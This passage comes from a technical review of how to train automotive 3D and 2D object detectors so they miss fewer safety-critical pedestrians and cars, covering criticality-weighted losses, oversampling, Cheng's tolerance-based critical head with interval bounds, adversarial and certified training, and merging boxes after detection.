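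| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 1 | 16 | 253 | 41.1% | 83.0% |
| RetinaNet | Safety-adapted | 15 | 222 | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 2 | 13 | 136 | 64.9% | 31.6% |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 1 | 27 | 230 | 53.5% | 32.0% |
| FCOS | Safety-adapted | 8 | 137 | 64.4% | 32.2% |

The safety-adapted loss removed four of RetinaNet's 19 critical misses and five of FCOS's 13. With FCOS, critical recall rose at all four levels of visibility, so the gain wasn't limited to pedestrians in plain view. Non-critical recall fell slightly with both detectors, much as in the two-pedestrian example. The size of that fall is uncertain because a second table in the paper lists higher non-critical recall (49.2% and 66.9%) for the same safety-adapted detectors.

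The difference is only four or five pedestrians, and the same person can appear in several frames, so chance could account for much of it. Weighting by criticality also contributed little to the RetinaNet result. Setting γ to 1 for everyone left 16 critical misses, one more than the safety-adapted loss, and gave higher precision, although it missed more pedestrians in the other groups. FCOS provides better evidence for weighting by criticality, because setting γ to 1 for everyone doubled its critical misses to 27.

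Lyssenko and colleagues also tested each half of the score separately. Distance alone matched the full score's critical recall with both detectors (90.6% and 95.0%), so reachability analysis may not be worth the effort for training. But distance alone also gave the lowest precision, 72.1% for RetinaNet, which means 39 false detections for every 100 correct ones, compared with 28 for the ordinary focal loss.

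Both detectors draw 2D boxes in an image. A 3D detector also has to estimate where the pedestrian is standing, and a higher probability doesn't improve that estimate. If it places the pedestrian 3 m too far away, the pedestrian still counts as missed under the nuScenes 2 m threshold. With lidar, nearby pedestrians also return more points, and the critical misses may have other causes. The result therefore needs to be replicated in 3D. As of 2026, Kaul and colleagues describe existing safety-aware training as limited to specific classes.

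### Weighting by distance, class or planner in 3D

Published distance weights for 3D detectors mostly favour distant objects, whereas weighting by Cheng's critical area would favour nearby ones. *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) weights each distance band in inverse proportion to the number of objects in it. Objects within 50 m get a weight of 0.36 and those between 200 and 250 m get 52.3, about 145 times as much. This makes sense on a motorway, where stopping distances are long, but it could leave too little training emphasis on a pedestrian 10 m ahead.

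*ATN3D* (2026), a detector that combines lidar and radar, shows the trade-off. It multiplies an object's loss by 1 + β·r^K, where r is the object's distance divided by the maximum range. The table gives mean average precision in simulated heavy fog on VoD, a driving dataset with cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

| Distance weighting | Objects up to 30 m away | Objects beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 19.1% |
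| β = 0.5, K = 1 | 48.3% | 19.6% |
| β = 0.5, K = 2 | 49.2% | 21.2% |
| β = 0.7, K = 1 | 46.6% | 19.8% |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 gained 0.2 points at long range and lost 1.7 points at short range. The first row is less useful as a baseline because its values match those of an older detector, L4DR, while the row with β = 0.5 and K = 2 matches the complete *ATN3D*, which has three other improvements. In a separate test, adding only the distance weighting raised average precision in heavy fog from 68.2% to 69.7%, but the test didn't separate near objects from far ones. None of these experiments includes a weight that falls with distance, which would be easy to test in the same way.

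Weighting by class emphasizes pedestrians and cyclists more, wherever they are. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) applied class weights to the image detector YOLOv8m. Recall rose from 0.300 to 0.480, but average precision over a range of overlap thresholds fell by almost a third, from 0.462 to 0.316, which the paper calls a slight decrease. Both metrics are averages over all distances, so they don't show how many of the extra detections were of people near the vehicle.

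A planner can also provide the weights. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) measures how sensitive the ego vehicle's plan is to each road user and adjusts the nuScenes matching distance accordingly. This lowered the tested detector's score, which suggests that some of its errors involved objects that mattered to the plan. The method is for evaluation only. Using the same sensitivities in training would be straightforward in principle, but the resulting detector would depend on that planner and might not suit a later one.

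### Showing the network more of the right scenes

Sampling a frame three times as often has the same effect on the expected loss as multiplying its loss by three. Oversampling is popular because it requires no changes to the loss function or the detector. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues used it to train the detector that won the 2019 nuScenes challenge (*Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, 2019).

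*GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) bases each class's sampling weight on how rare it is and how well lidar captures it. In the nuScenes training data, cars outnumber bicycles by 41.5 to 1, and the average bicycle has only 17 lidar points, compared with 98 for a car. Bicycles get a weight of 5.61 and cars 1.49. Each frame gets the highest weight of any class in it, so a frame with a bicycle is about 3.8 times as likely to be drawn as one with only cars.

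They trained CenterPoint and PointPillars twice each, with and without the new sampling. Average precision for bicycles and motorcycles rose in all four comparisons, including a rise from 30.6% to 35.9% for bicycles in one CenterPoint run. Overall mAP gained 0.9 points on average. It is less clear whether the lidar part of the formula caused these gains. In shorter runs, sampling by rarity alone gave the same mAP as ordinary training to four decimal places, with both random seeds. This match would be odd if the sampling had changed which frames were used for training.

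The benefit for cyclists disappeared on KITTI, where their average precision changed by +0.4, −2.7 and +1.8 points in three runs. KITTI's training data contains only 734 cyclists in 514 frames, and repeating them adds no new examples.

All these results are averages over distance, and a rare class isn't the same as a dangerous scene. A team could use the same sampler but weight frames by hazard, for instance by repeating those with an object in the critical area. To find scenes that are missing from the data, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) estimates how unusual each object's features are and selects the rarest for human annotation. This improved performance on rare objects by 31%. The method would help with an oddly shaped trailer, but not with an ordinary pedestrian stepping off the kerb, whose features are common.

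### Training later stages on earlier misses

*FocalFormer3D* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a lidar detector that searches the bird's-eye map for likely object centres in three stages. After each stage, the detector masks the places where it has already found something, and training focuses the next stage on the objects still missing. A final component rescores all the candidates to remove false detections.

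With 200 candidates per scene, the first part of the detector found 75.2% of objects on average, compared with 70.7% for the similar TransFusion-L. With 600 candidates it found 79.2%, but some of that increase comes from proposing more boxes. mAP rose only from 63.1% to 63.3% at first, then to 65.1% after Chen and colleagues added simple rescoring and 66.5% with the full final component. Finding more objects therefore did little to raise mAP until the detector could tell them from the additional false detections.

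The extra stages target whatever the earlier ones missed, dangerous or not. Compared with TransFusion-L, candidate recall rose more in relative terms for trailers (30.8%) than for bicycles (13.7%) or pedestrians (5.9%), and it fell by 1.4% for cars. Chen and colleagues give no results by distance or criticality. *FocalComm* (Shenkut and Bhagavatula, 2025) extends the method to vehicles and roadside sensors that share data. It reports a strong gain for pedestrians but gives no separate results for those in danger.

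### Phantoms, confidence and scarce examples

An object has a criticality score, but an empty place has none. Most of these methods therefore raise the weight of objects and leave the background as it was, which encourages phantoms. Suppose the network can't tell whether a certain faint shape is a pedestrian or a post, and in the training data it is a pedestrian 25% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives such shapes a probability of 0.25. If pedestrians have a weight of w and their true share is q, the best probability becomes

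p = w·q / (w·q + 1 − q)

With w = 3, this gives a score of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, the detector now finds all these pedestrians, but it also mistakes three posts for pedestrians for each one it finds.

The 0.5 is also misleading as a confidence score. Only a quarter of these shapes are pedestrians, so a tracker or planner that relies on it will overestimate the chance of a pedestrian. In the 3D tests of focal loss, typical scores fell as the focal exponent γ rose. If a loss lowers the exponent only for critical pedestrians, the same score will probably correspond to different probabilities near the vehicle and far away. Engineers can recalibrate scores on separate data, ideally by distance. They could also weight objects and background equally within the critical area. Training would still concentrate on that area, but the best probability for the faint shape would stay at 0.25 and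 the loss would no longer favour false detections.

Large weights also make training depend on a few examples. If 2% of objects are critical and each has a weight of 50, they provide about half of the total weight. A sample of 1,000 objects weighted this way carries only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics, (Σw)² / Σw². The network may then memorise the critical pedestrians in its training data instead of learning to find others.

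Errors in speed can put those large weights on the wrong objects. In the braking formula of Kaul and colleagues, the required deceleration grows with the square of the closing speed. For an object 20 m ahead and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is 2.9 m/s². If the annotation overstates the closing speed by 20%, the required deceleration rises to 4.4 m/s², and a harmless object is treated as critical. Understating the speed is worse for hardening, because a dangerous object loses its extra weight. Distance-based weights avoid this problem, which is another reason to try them first.

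### Comparison with a lower confidence threshold

A team can also reduce misses without retraining, by lowering the confidence threshold. In the example of the faint shape, tripling the weight of pedestrians has the same effect as lowering the original detector's threshold from 0.4 to 0.18. With either change, the detector finds the same pedestrians and adds the same phantoms. If the weight applies only near the vehicle, lowering the threshold only for boxes in that area has the same effect.

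Reweighting is more useful than lowering the score threshold only if it improves the ranking, so that real pedestrians score higher relative to posts. That can happen when the network learns features it previously neglected. It could then detect a pedestrian whose original score was too close to zero for any practical threshold to recover.

Counting misses at one fixed threshold can't separate the two effects. Suppose a detector misses 12 of 100 critical pedestrians and reports 20 phantoms, and after reweighting it misses 8 and reports 35. If the original detector also misses 8 when its threshold is lowered until it reports 35 phantoms, the reweighting has achieved nothing. If it still misses 11, the reweighted detector detects three more pedestrians with the same number of phantoms. A fair test therefore sets each detector's threshold so that both report the same number of phantoms in the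 critical area, then compares critical misses.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their method with a scene where this would matter. At a threshold of 0.3, a detector with ordinary training reported neither of two bicycles, while theirs found both, with scores of 0.33 and 0.52. If the original detector had scored the first bicycle at 0.28, lowering the threshold slightly would also have detected it.

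Lyssenko and colleagues don't make the comparison either. Overall precision hardly changed, which suggests that phantoms did not increase generally. But critical pedestrians are only 2% of the total, so phantoms near the vehicle could have increased considerably without affecting that figure. Average precision, which covers all thresholds, fell slightly, from 44.1% to 44.0% for RetinaNet and from 47.6% to 47.4% for FCOS, so the ranking of pedestrians as a whole did not improve, though it may have improved for the critical ones. Lyssenko and colleagues couldn't calculate precision by zone because a phantom in an image has no annotated 3D position. A 3D detector predicts a position for every phantom, so it is possible to count those in the critical area and run the fair test there.

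## Training a separate output head for the critical area

Reweighting the loss makes near and distant objects compete for the same network weights. Cheng's 2020 proposal avoids this by giving the critical area its own output head, which engineers can retrain without changing any detection elsewhere. The new head's loss reaches zero once every prediction is accurate enough for the planner. Cheng proves two results about what zero loss guarantees.

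### Two heads on one backbone

Cheng starts with an ordinary trained PIXOR and freezes its backbone, so further training doesn't change how it computes features. Cheng then makes two copies of the output head. One keeps its original weights and covers the cells outside the critical area. Cheng continues training only the other copy, which covers the 75 by 75 cells inside the critical area. On the road, both heads use the same features.

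This design leaves the original network's outputs outside the critical area unchanged, so the team doesn't have to check whether hardening has made them worse. But the frozen backbone limits what hardening can achieve. If the backbone produces nearly the same features for a half-hidden car as for a hedge, no head can reliably tell them apart. Cheng does not compare the design with one that also retrains the backbone, so nobody knows how much freezing it limits the improvement.

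A car that straddles the 30 m line between the two areas covers cells belonging to both heads, so both can detect it. Because Cheng post-processes the two areas separately, the planner may receive two overlapping boxes for one car. The planner would still avoid the car, but the tracking software could track it as two vehicles.

### A loss with tolerances

PIXOR's ordinary loss reaches zero only if every probability is exactly right and every box is perfect. Cheng's loss is zero under weaker conditions that follow from the specification. Let τ be the confidence threshold. In a cell with a car, the probability must be at least τ, and each of the six box values must be within a tolerance δ of its label. In an empty cell, the probability must be no higher than τ. Any value outside its permitted range adds its distance from that range to the loss:

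dist(v, low, up) = max(0, low − v, v − up)

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the position tolerance is 0.1 m. A car with a probability of 0.4 and a box 0.25 m off in one direction adds 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 to the loss.

This is the distance in Cheng's PyTorch code. The paper formally defines it as min(|v − low|, |v − up|), which is not zero inside the range. With τ = 0.5, this definition would assign a loss of 0.4 to a correct detection with a probability of 0.9, so training would pull confident detections back towards the threshold. A perfect box value would also have a higher loss than one at the edge of its tolerance. The code matches Cheng's explanation, so anyone implementing the method should follow the code.

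The paper's formula for the total loss also mistakenly includes the box term in empty cells, where the text requires only a low probability. An empty cell has no true box, so the network would learn to reproduce meaningless placeholder values. Multiplying the box term by the label (1 for a car, 0 for background) fixes this.

The tolerances make training concentrate on cells that fail the specification. A background cell with a 1% probability of a car adds nothing to the loss, so thousands of such cells can't outweigh a missed car, and the method doesn't need focal loss to suppress them.

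The loss gives little help with the worst misses, though. For a missed car that the network assigns probability p, training pushes the raw score up with strength p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p under cross-entropy, so at p = 0.01 the push is a hundredth as strong. The probability term also can't exceed τ, so with τ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1 m, missing a car completely adds no more to the loss than placing its box 0.6 m from its true position. Measuring the shortfall in the raw score, before the network converts it to a probability, would remove both problems. The loss would still be zero in exactly the same cases, so Cheng's proofs would still hold.

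A zero loss also leaves no safety margin. Once a car reaches a probability of 0.501, training no longer pushes its probability up, although a slightly different view of the same car might give 0.499. Training with a higher τ than the one used on the road would provide a margin, at least on the training data.

### How much buffer the tolerances require

Cheng's first result, Lemma 1, connects the tolerances to the planner. If the loss in a car's cell is zero, the predicted box may still leave part of the annotated box uncovered, but only by a limited amount, which is calculated by combining three errors. Enlarging the predicted box by that amount guarantees that it covers the whole annotated box.

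The centre can be off by up to δ_x in one direction and δ_y in the other, so it is at most d = √(δ_x² + δ_y²) from its true position.

Cheng takes PIXOR's logarithms of length and width to base 10, so a tolerance of δ in the logarithm allows the true length or width to be up to 10^δ times the predicted one. L and W are the largest true length and width allowed for a predicted length l and width w. An engineer has to use the same base as the network's code.

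The true box may also be rotated by an angle φ relative to the predicted one. A rectangle aligned with the predicted box then has to be L cos φ + W sin φ long and L sin φ + W cos φ wide to contain it. Half of the excess belongs on each side:

d_l = ½ (L cos φ + W sin φ − l)

d_w = ½ (L sin φ + W cos φ − w)

Each takes its value at the worst angle the tolerances allow. The required buffer is d + d_l in length and d + d_w in width.

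Suppose a detector predicts a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with position tolerances of 0.1 m, log-size tolerances of 0.01 and a heading within 10° of the true one. The true car can be up to 4.60 m long and 1.84 m wide. If its heading is off by the full 10°, a rectangle aligned with the predicted box must measure 4.85 by 2.61 m to contain it.

| Source of error | Buffer at front and rear | Buffer on left and right |
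|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.14 m | 0.14 m |
| Size and heading | 0.18 m | 0.41 m |
| Total | 0.32 m | 0.55 m |

Because of the factor ½, these are the amounts to add on each side. Cheng describes enlarging the length and width by these amounts, which is easy to misread as the total increase. Adding only 0.32 m to the total length would move each end by 0.16 m, half of what the proof requires. The correct box is 5.14 m long and 2.90 m wide, 14% longer and 61% wider than the original prediction.

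Most of the sideways buffer comes from the heading error, because a small rotation swings the ends of a long object sideways. Cheng rounds the heading limit up to 10° for sine and cosine errors of up to 0.1 each, but those tolerances permit at most about 8.1°. Using 8.1° would reduce the sideways buffer from 0.55 m to 0.48 m, just within the 0.5 m safety margin that Tanaka and colleagues assume for a planner.

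Cheng suggests keeping the buffer constant across predictions by assuming a maximum vehicle size of 6 by 2.5 m and monitoring for larger predictions on the road. With the tolerances above, that buffer is 0.39 m at each end and 0.68 m on each side. A 12 m bus of the same width would need 1.2 m on each side, enough to block part of the next lane. A detector for long vehicles therefore needs a much tighter heading tolerance.

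Because non-maximum suppression could delete the box that carries this guarantee, Cheng replaces it in the critical area with non-max-inclusion, which merges overlapping boxes.

### Bounding the effect of small changes

Lemma 1 applies only to the exact input that produced the zero loss. Cheng's second version of the critical head extends the requirement to slightly different inputs with interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used IBP to train provably robust image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). During training, each feature entering the last layers of the head becomes an interval, from Ξ below its actual value to Ξ above it. Each layer then calculates the lowest and highest values its outputs could take.

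Suppose a neuron has the weights +1 and −1 and receives the features 0.5 and 0.3, so its normal output is 0.2. With Ξ = 0.001, the first feature can lie between 0.499 and 0.501 and the second between 0.299 and 0.301. The output is lowest when the first feature is lowest and the second is highest:

lower bound = 0.499 − 0.301 = 0.198

upper bound = 0.501 − 0.299 = 0.202

In general, a lower bound combines positive weights with the lower ends of the input intervals and negative weights with the upper ends. An upper bound does the opposite. Computing both bounds takes about twice as much calculation as an ordinary pass through those layers, which is practical for training.

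The bounds are safe but can be much too wide. Suppose the next layer subtracts one copy of this neuron from another. The result is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent and calculates a range from −0.004 to 0.004. The excess can build up with every layer, which is a good reason to start the intervals near the output. Gowal and colleagues found that a suitable loss and training schedule can produce weights that give tight bounds.

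Cheng's robust loss applies the tolerances to the ends of the intervals. For the loss to be zero, the lower bound of the probability must be at least τ in a cell with a car, and the upper bound must be at most τ in an empty cell. Both ends of every box interval must also be within δ of the label, which ensures that every value between them is too. With τ set to 0.5, a car with a probability of 0.54 and an interval from 0.46 to 0.62 has an ordinary tolerance loss of zero but a robust loss of 0.04.

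### What a zero robust loss guarantees

Lemma 2 applies to a training example for which the robust loss in a cell is zero. If every feature of another input differs from that of the training example by at most Ξ at the layer where the intervals begin, the network's output for that input lies within the calculated intervals. If the cell contained a car, the detector will therefore still report it with a probability of at least τ and every box value within its tolerance. Lemma 1 then gives the buffer that covers the annotated car.

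The proof is sound, but it covers very few of the scenes a vehicle meets on the road. It applies only to training examples that have reached zero loss and to inputs almost identical to them in the network's internal features. A new street scene will normally differ from every training example by far more than Ξ in at least some features, so the lemma doesn't apply to it.

Ξ also doesn't correspond to any stated change in the sensor data. An engineer can't translate 0.001 into a number of missing lidar points or a density of fog, because the frozen backbone sits between the sensor and the intervals and may amplify a tiny change. Starting the intervals at the raw input would give the guarantee a physical meaning, but they would then pass through the whole backbone and could become too wide to be useful.

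### Whether the published code keeps the bounds valid

Cheng prints the code for the critical head in the paper's appendix. The intervals begin three layers before the output. The first two layers separate positive and negative weights correctly, but the last does not. It calculates the lower bound by applying the ordinary layer to all the lower ends, and the upper bound by applying it to all the upper ends.

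For the neuron with weights +1 and −1, this method gives 0.499 − 0.299 = 0.200 as the lower bound and 0.501 − 0.301 = 0.200 as the upper bound. The interval shrinks to a single point, although the true output can be anywhere between 0.198 and 0.202. If all the weights are negative, the computed lower bound is above the upper one.

The error grows with the number of inputs. With 100 weights of equal size and random sign, most of the positive and negative effects cancel, and the calculated interval is typically about a tenth of its proper width. The robust loss can then be zero even though a permitted change would push a car below the threshold. The proof of Lemma 2 requires intervals that contain every possible output, so the guarantee does not hold for a head trained with this code. The fix is to separate the weights in the last layer in the same way as in the two layers before it.

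Batch normalisation, which rescales features inside the network, causes a smaller problem. In PyTorch's training mode, it uses the current batch's statistics, but in the deployed network it uses stored averages. The published code calculates intervals only in training mode, so a zero loss there doesn't strictly carry over to the deployed network, even for the same scan. A team that wants the guarantee should recalculate the robust loss with the stored averages after training.

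### Cheng's trial on KITTI

A brief experiment in Cheng's appendix uses an open-source version of PIXOR on KITTI, with Ξ = 0.001, τ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01 for every box value. The robust loss was already zero for some ordinary models before any hardening. Cheng takes this to mean that the networks naturally tolerate very small changes to their features, and suggests increasing Ξ to make them more robust.

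The result is hard to accept as evidence of robustness. The intervals start directly after a batch-normalisation layer, where features typically have a spread of around 1, so a change of 0.001 is probably negligible. The faulty last layer may have made the intervals even narrower.

A zero loss also implies surprising accuracy. If the box values are in metres, every car's centre would have to be within 1 cm of its label in each direction. The lidar itself is less accurate than that, and a network could match human annotations so closely only on examples it had largely memorised. Cheng doesn't state how many examples the calculation included.

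Above all, the trial includes no count of missed cars before and after training with the new loss. It shows that the loss can be computed on a real detector, but it provides no evidence that the critical head makes fewer hazardous errors. Later experiments with other methods provide better evidence on whether robust training helps 3D detectors.

### Training on attacks and corrupted data

Adversarial training has the same aim as the robust loss but provides no proof. It searches for changes to the input that make the detector fail, rather than calculating bounds, and then trains the detector on them. The search can miss the worst case, but adversarial training can work directly on the sensor data and retrain the whole network.

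In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) simulated objects on car roofs and optimised one shape to make PIXOR miss as many of the cars underneath as possible. They counted a car as hidden if PIXOR had detected it without the object but no longer produced a box with an IoU above 0.7 once the object was added, so some hidden cars may still have had a badly placed box.

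They compared adversarial training with the much simpler defence of adding randomly shaped objects to car roofs in the training data. After retraining PIXOR, they optimised a new shape against each hardened version. This is a stricter test, because a defence that withstands an old attack can still fail against a new one.

A second experiment, reported in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* by Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), used MMF, a detector that combines lidar and camera data, and XENITH, a dataset recorded by self-driving cars in North American cities. Here the optimisation changed both the shape and the colouring of the rooftop object. One version of the defence added feature denoising layers to the image backbone to smooth out disturbances. The table shows the share of cars that the object hid from the detector and the average precision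 on unaltered data.

| Detector | Training | Cars hidden | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | Ordinary | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| PIXOR | Random rooftop objects | 14.4% | 74.9% |
| PIXOR | Adversarial | 10.8% | 74.0% |
| MMF | Ordinary | 43.2% | 84.6% |
| MMF | Adversarial | 7.8% | about 84.1% |
| MMF | Adversarial, with denoising | 3.6% | 84.0% |

The improvement is large in both experiments, and average precision falls by less than one point. For PIXOR, training with random objects achieved about 95% of the reduction that adversarial training did, with no loss of accuracy. Much of the original weakness therefore seems to come from a lack of unusual roof loads in the training data, which a team can correct without simulating an attacker.

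This matters even if nobody attacks a vehicle, because ordinary roof loads can also hide cars. Before optimisation, a canoe on the roof hid 26.9% of the cars from PIXOR, and a couch hid 23.3%. When Tu, Ren and colleagues optimised these shapes with small changes, the figures rose to 59.5% and 68.6%. After adversarial training, the altered canoe still hid 18.7% of cars and the altered couch 5.6%. Long loads apparently remain difficult, although the experiment doesn't show how well the hardened detector handles an unaltered canoe.

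Training was much less successful against phantoms. The rooftop object made MMF report at least one phantom in 11.8% of cases, and adversarial training with denoising reduced this only to 7.5%. Phantoms persist because the detector assigns image features to lidar points by projecting the points onto the image. A rooftop object and a distant point behind it can be only a few pixels apart there, so a small projection error gives the distant point the object's features. The camera also takes its picture in an instant while the lidar is still turning, which adds to the misalignment. A better head would not correct this, because the error arises before the features reach it.

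The same experiment raises doubts about freezing the backbone. Optimising the object against the lidar data alone hid 9.5% of the cars, while optimising it against the camera data alone hid 42.8%, so most of the weakness was in the image features. Adding the denoising layers inside the image backbone roughly halved the remaining misses. A critical head on a frozen backbone would have had to use the vulnerable features unchanged.

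Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another, as Tu and colleagues warn. *SABER* (2025) replaced 10% of the training data for BEVDet, a camera-based detector, with images containing adversarial pixel noise and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. An object inserted into the scene still misled the fine-tuned detector, even though the object had been optimised against the original one. Two epochs of this training is a mild defence, so longer training might still help.

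More recent camera detectors also recover well when they are fine-tuned on the same type of disturbance used in the test. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) tested adversarial patterns on vehicles. The patterns reduced BEVFormer-base's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191, and fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged examples brought it back to 0.615. CVT's score fell from 0.609 to 0.307 and recovered to 0.567. The training examples used different camera arrangements from the test but the same type of camouflage, so the nearly complete recovery is less impressive than it would be against a newly optimised pattern.

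Lidar detectors have not become more robust as their accuracy has improved. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) compared two recent detectors, FocalFormer3D and PillarNeSt, with the older CenterPoint and PointPillars. On nuScenes, an attack that slightly shifted the lidar points reduced average precision for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 81.5% in FocalFormer3D and by 23.9% in PointPillars, relative to each detector's normal value. But PointPillars lost 85.4% of its precision for cars when the attack added points instead.

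In these tests, attacks that shifted points or disrupted the network's features were about as effective on objects within 20 m as on distant ones, even though nearby objects return more points. This supports Cheng's decision to require robustness in the critical area specifically. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data and using training methods that take distance into account.

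Greater robustness might come with some loss of accuracy. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) proposes a balanced form of adversarial focal training for this reason. It also finds that simply flipping the input helps little once an attacker knows about the defence.

Fog, sensor faults and missing data are more common than attacks, and a team can train for them directly. Masked-modal training, for example, removes one sensor's data from some training examples so that the detector learns to work without it. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark of five camera-lidar detectors under ten types of corruption, found signs that this helps but could not establish whether it works across different architectures. Detectors that process each sensor's data independently also tended to be more robust than those that combine features early.

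*RESBev* (2026) instead describes an add-on for existing bird's-eye-view networks. On nuScenes, the add-on improved robustness to attacks and natural corruption, including types of corruption absent from its training. Such transfer is particularly useful for the critical area because no team can list every disturbance in advance.

### From empirical to certified robustness

None of these methods can prove that a detector will withstand every change of a given size. Certified training attempts this by minimising an upper bound on the worst possible loss, as Cheng's robust loss is meant to do. Most research on certified training concerns small image classifiers, where progress has been mixed.

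The difference from adversarial training is clearest on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested networks against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained network classified 98.95% of the digits correctly under attack, but verification could prove robustness for almost none of them. A network with certified training classified slightly fewer correctly under attack, 98.58%, but verification proved robustness for 98.52% of the digits. The loss of accuracy on unaltered digits can also be small. Another certified method scored 99.18%, compared with 99.50% for standard training.

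Results are far worse on harder images and with larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects such as cars and animals, SABR, a leading certified method, classified only 36.1% of images correctly under attack when each pixel could change by 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress on changes this large has stalled and that the original IBP method is still competitive. They add that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test data, which makes published results look better than they are.

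Two of their findings would be useful for Cheng's critical head. The best results depended on a gradual transition from the ordinary loss to the certified one, and training normally increases the permitted change step by step as well. A team could train the critical head the same way, starting at Ξ = 0 and raising it slowly while keeping some of the ordinary tolerance loss.

Second, Kaulen and colleagues measure certified accuracy on images not used in training. For Cheng's design, this would mean calculating the robust loss on new annotated scenes and reporting the share of cars in the critical area with zero loss. Lemma 2 applies to any labelled example with zero loss, so each of those cars would have its own guarantee. The share would estimate how often the guarantee holds in similar traffic, which zero loss on the training data cannot do.

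A proof for an object detector also has to cover the predicted box. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses intervals to calculate the range of possible IoU values between a predicted box and the true one. This method goes further than Cheng's tolerances on individual box values, but they tested it on runways seen from landing aircraft and on handwritten digits, which are much simpler than traffic seen by a lidar.

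*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified actual 3D driving detectors with a different technique, randomised smoothing. It runs the detector on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and takes the median of each output. The method treats the detector as a black box, so the number of layers doesn't matter.

The proof relies on the fact that a small change to the input can shift the distribution of noisy outputs only so far. Let M_x be the total change in the image and M_p the total change in the point cloud, each measured as a straight-line distance over all the values. If the noise has standard deviations σ_x and σ_p, the new median can't fall below the percentile

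q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

of the original outputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each total change is half the standard deviation of its noise, q is 0.24. The new median confidence is then at least the 24th percentile of the original confidences. If that value is above the threshold, no change of this size can hide the object.

Huang and colleagues used this to certify robustness to changes in the position of a car ahead, which addresses the lack of a link between Ξ and the physical world. They divided the range of angles into steps of 0.1° and used the formula to cover the angles between steps. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenarios in which they could certify the result for every rotation up to the stated angle. Detection required a confidence above 0.8, and accurate placement required an IoU above 0.5.

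| Detector | Sensors | Detection, up to 10° | Detection, up to 30° | Placement, up to 10° | Placement, up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7% | 50.0% | 100% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Cheng's specification requires both detection and placement, and only CLOCs has useful guarantees for both. FocalsConv always reports the car but might place it badly. SECOND places it well at small angles, but its confidence falls below 0.8 with noise. A lower threshold could therefore change its detection result completely.

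Smoothing can also make a detector worse. CLOCs detected the car at all tested angles up to 20° in every scenario without smoothing, but in only 50.0% of scenarios with it. For angles up to 30°, smoothing raised the share from 3.2% to 50.0%. A team would have to decide whether the larger rotations are common enough to justify losing detections at the smaller ones.

These guarantees are still far from covering a critical area in traffic. They apply to one car in the CARLA simulator, with images of 64 by 87 pixels, and hold with 95% confidence. They depend on an assumption about how the sensor data change between neighbouring angles. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally but did not prove it. Covering the full range of rotations took 600,000 noisy samples, and every additional kind of movement would multiply the number of combinations to test.

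## Enlarging boxes after detection

Non-maximum suppression can delete the only box that covers a whole car. Engineers can prevent this by merging overlapping boxes, and they can also add a margin around every box, both without changing the network.

### Merging boxes instead of deleting them

Suppose the ego vehicle is at 0 and a car 4 m long and 2 m wide is straight ahead, between 10 and 14 m. Two neighbouring cells detect it:

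- Box A has a probability of 0.9 and the right size, but it extends from 10.4 to 14.4 m.
- Box B has a probability of 0.8, measures 4.2 by 2.1 m and extends from 9.9 to 14.1 m, so it covers the car completely.

The boxes have an IoU of 0.79, so suppression keeps A and deletes B. The planner then receives only A, which does not cover the nearest 0.4 m of the car.

Cheng's alternative, non-max-inclusion, handles the same boxes as follows:

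1. It discards boxes below the confidence threshold and sorts the rest by probability, which puts A first.
2. It takes A off the list and starts a group with it.
3. It moves every remaining box that overlaps A heavily into the group, so B joins.
4. It replaces the group with one box that contains all its members.
5. It repeats the process with the next most probable box until the list is empty.

The smallest merged box extends from 9.9 to 14.4 m and is 2.1 m wide. It covers the car and 0.4 m of free road beyond the car's far end. If B had overlapped A too little to join its group, B would have started a new group, and the planner would have received both boxes. Either way, every box above the threshold contributes to the output, as the Lemma 1 guarantee requires.

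Merging can't correct an error that all the boxes share. The candidate boxes for one car are computed from nearly the same features, so if the network misjudges the distance, they may all be 0.4 m too far away, and then the merged box will be too.

### Cheng's trial and the next lane

Cheng tried non-max-inclusion with PIXOR on KITTI. The algorithm merged up to 20 boxes for a single vehicle, and the merged box could be 60% wider and 30% longer than the most probable box. Cheng doesn't report the average growth or how many more cars the merged boxes covered.

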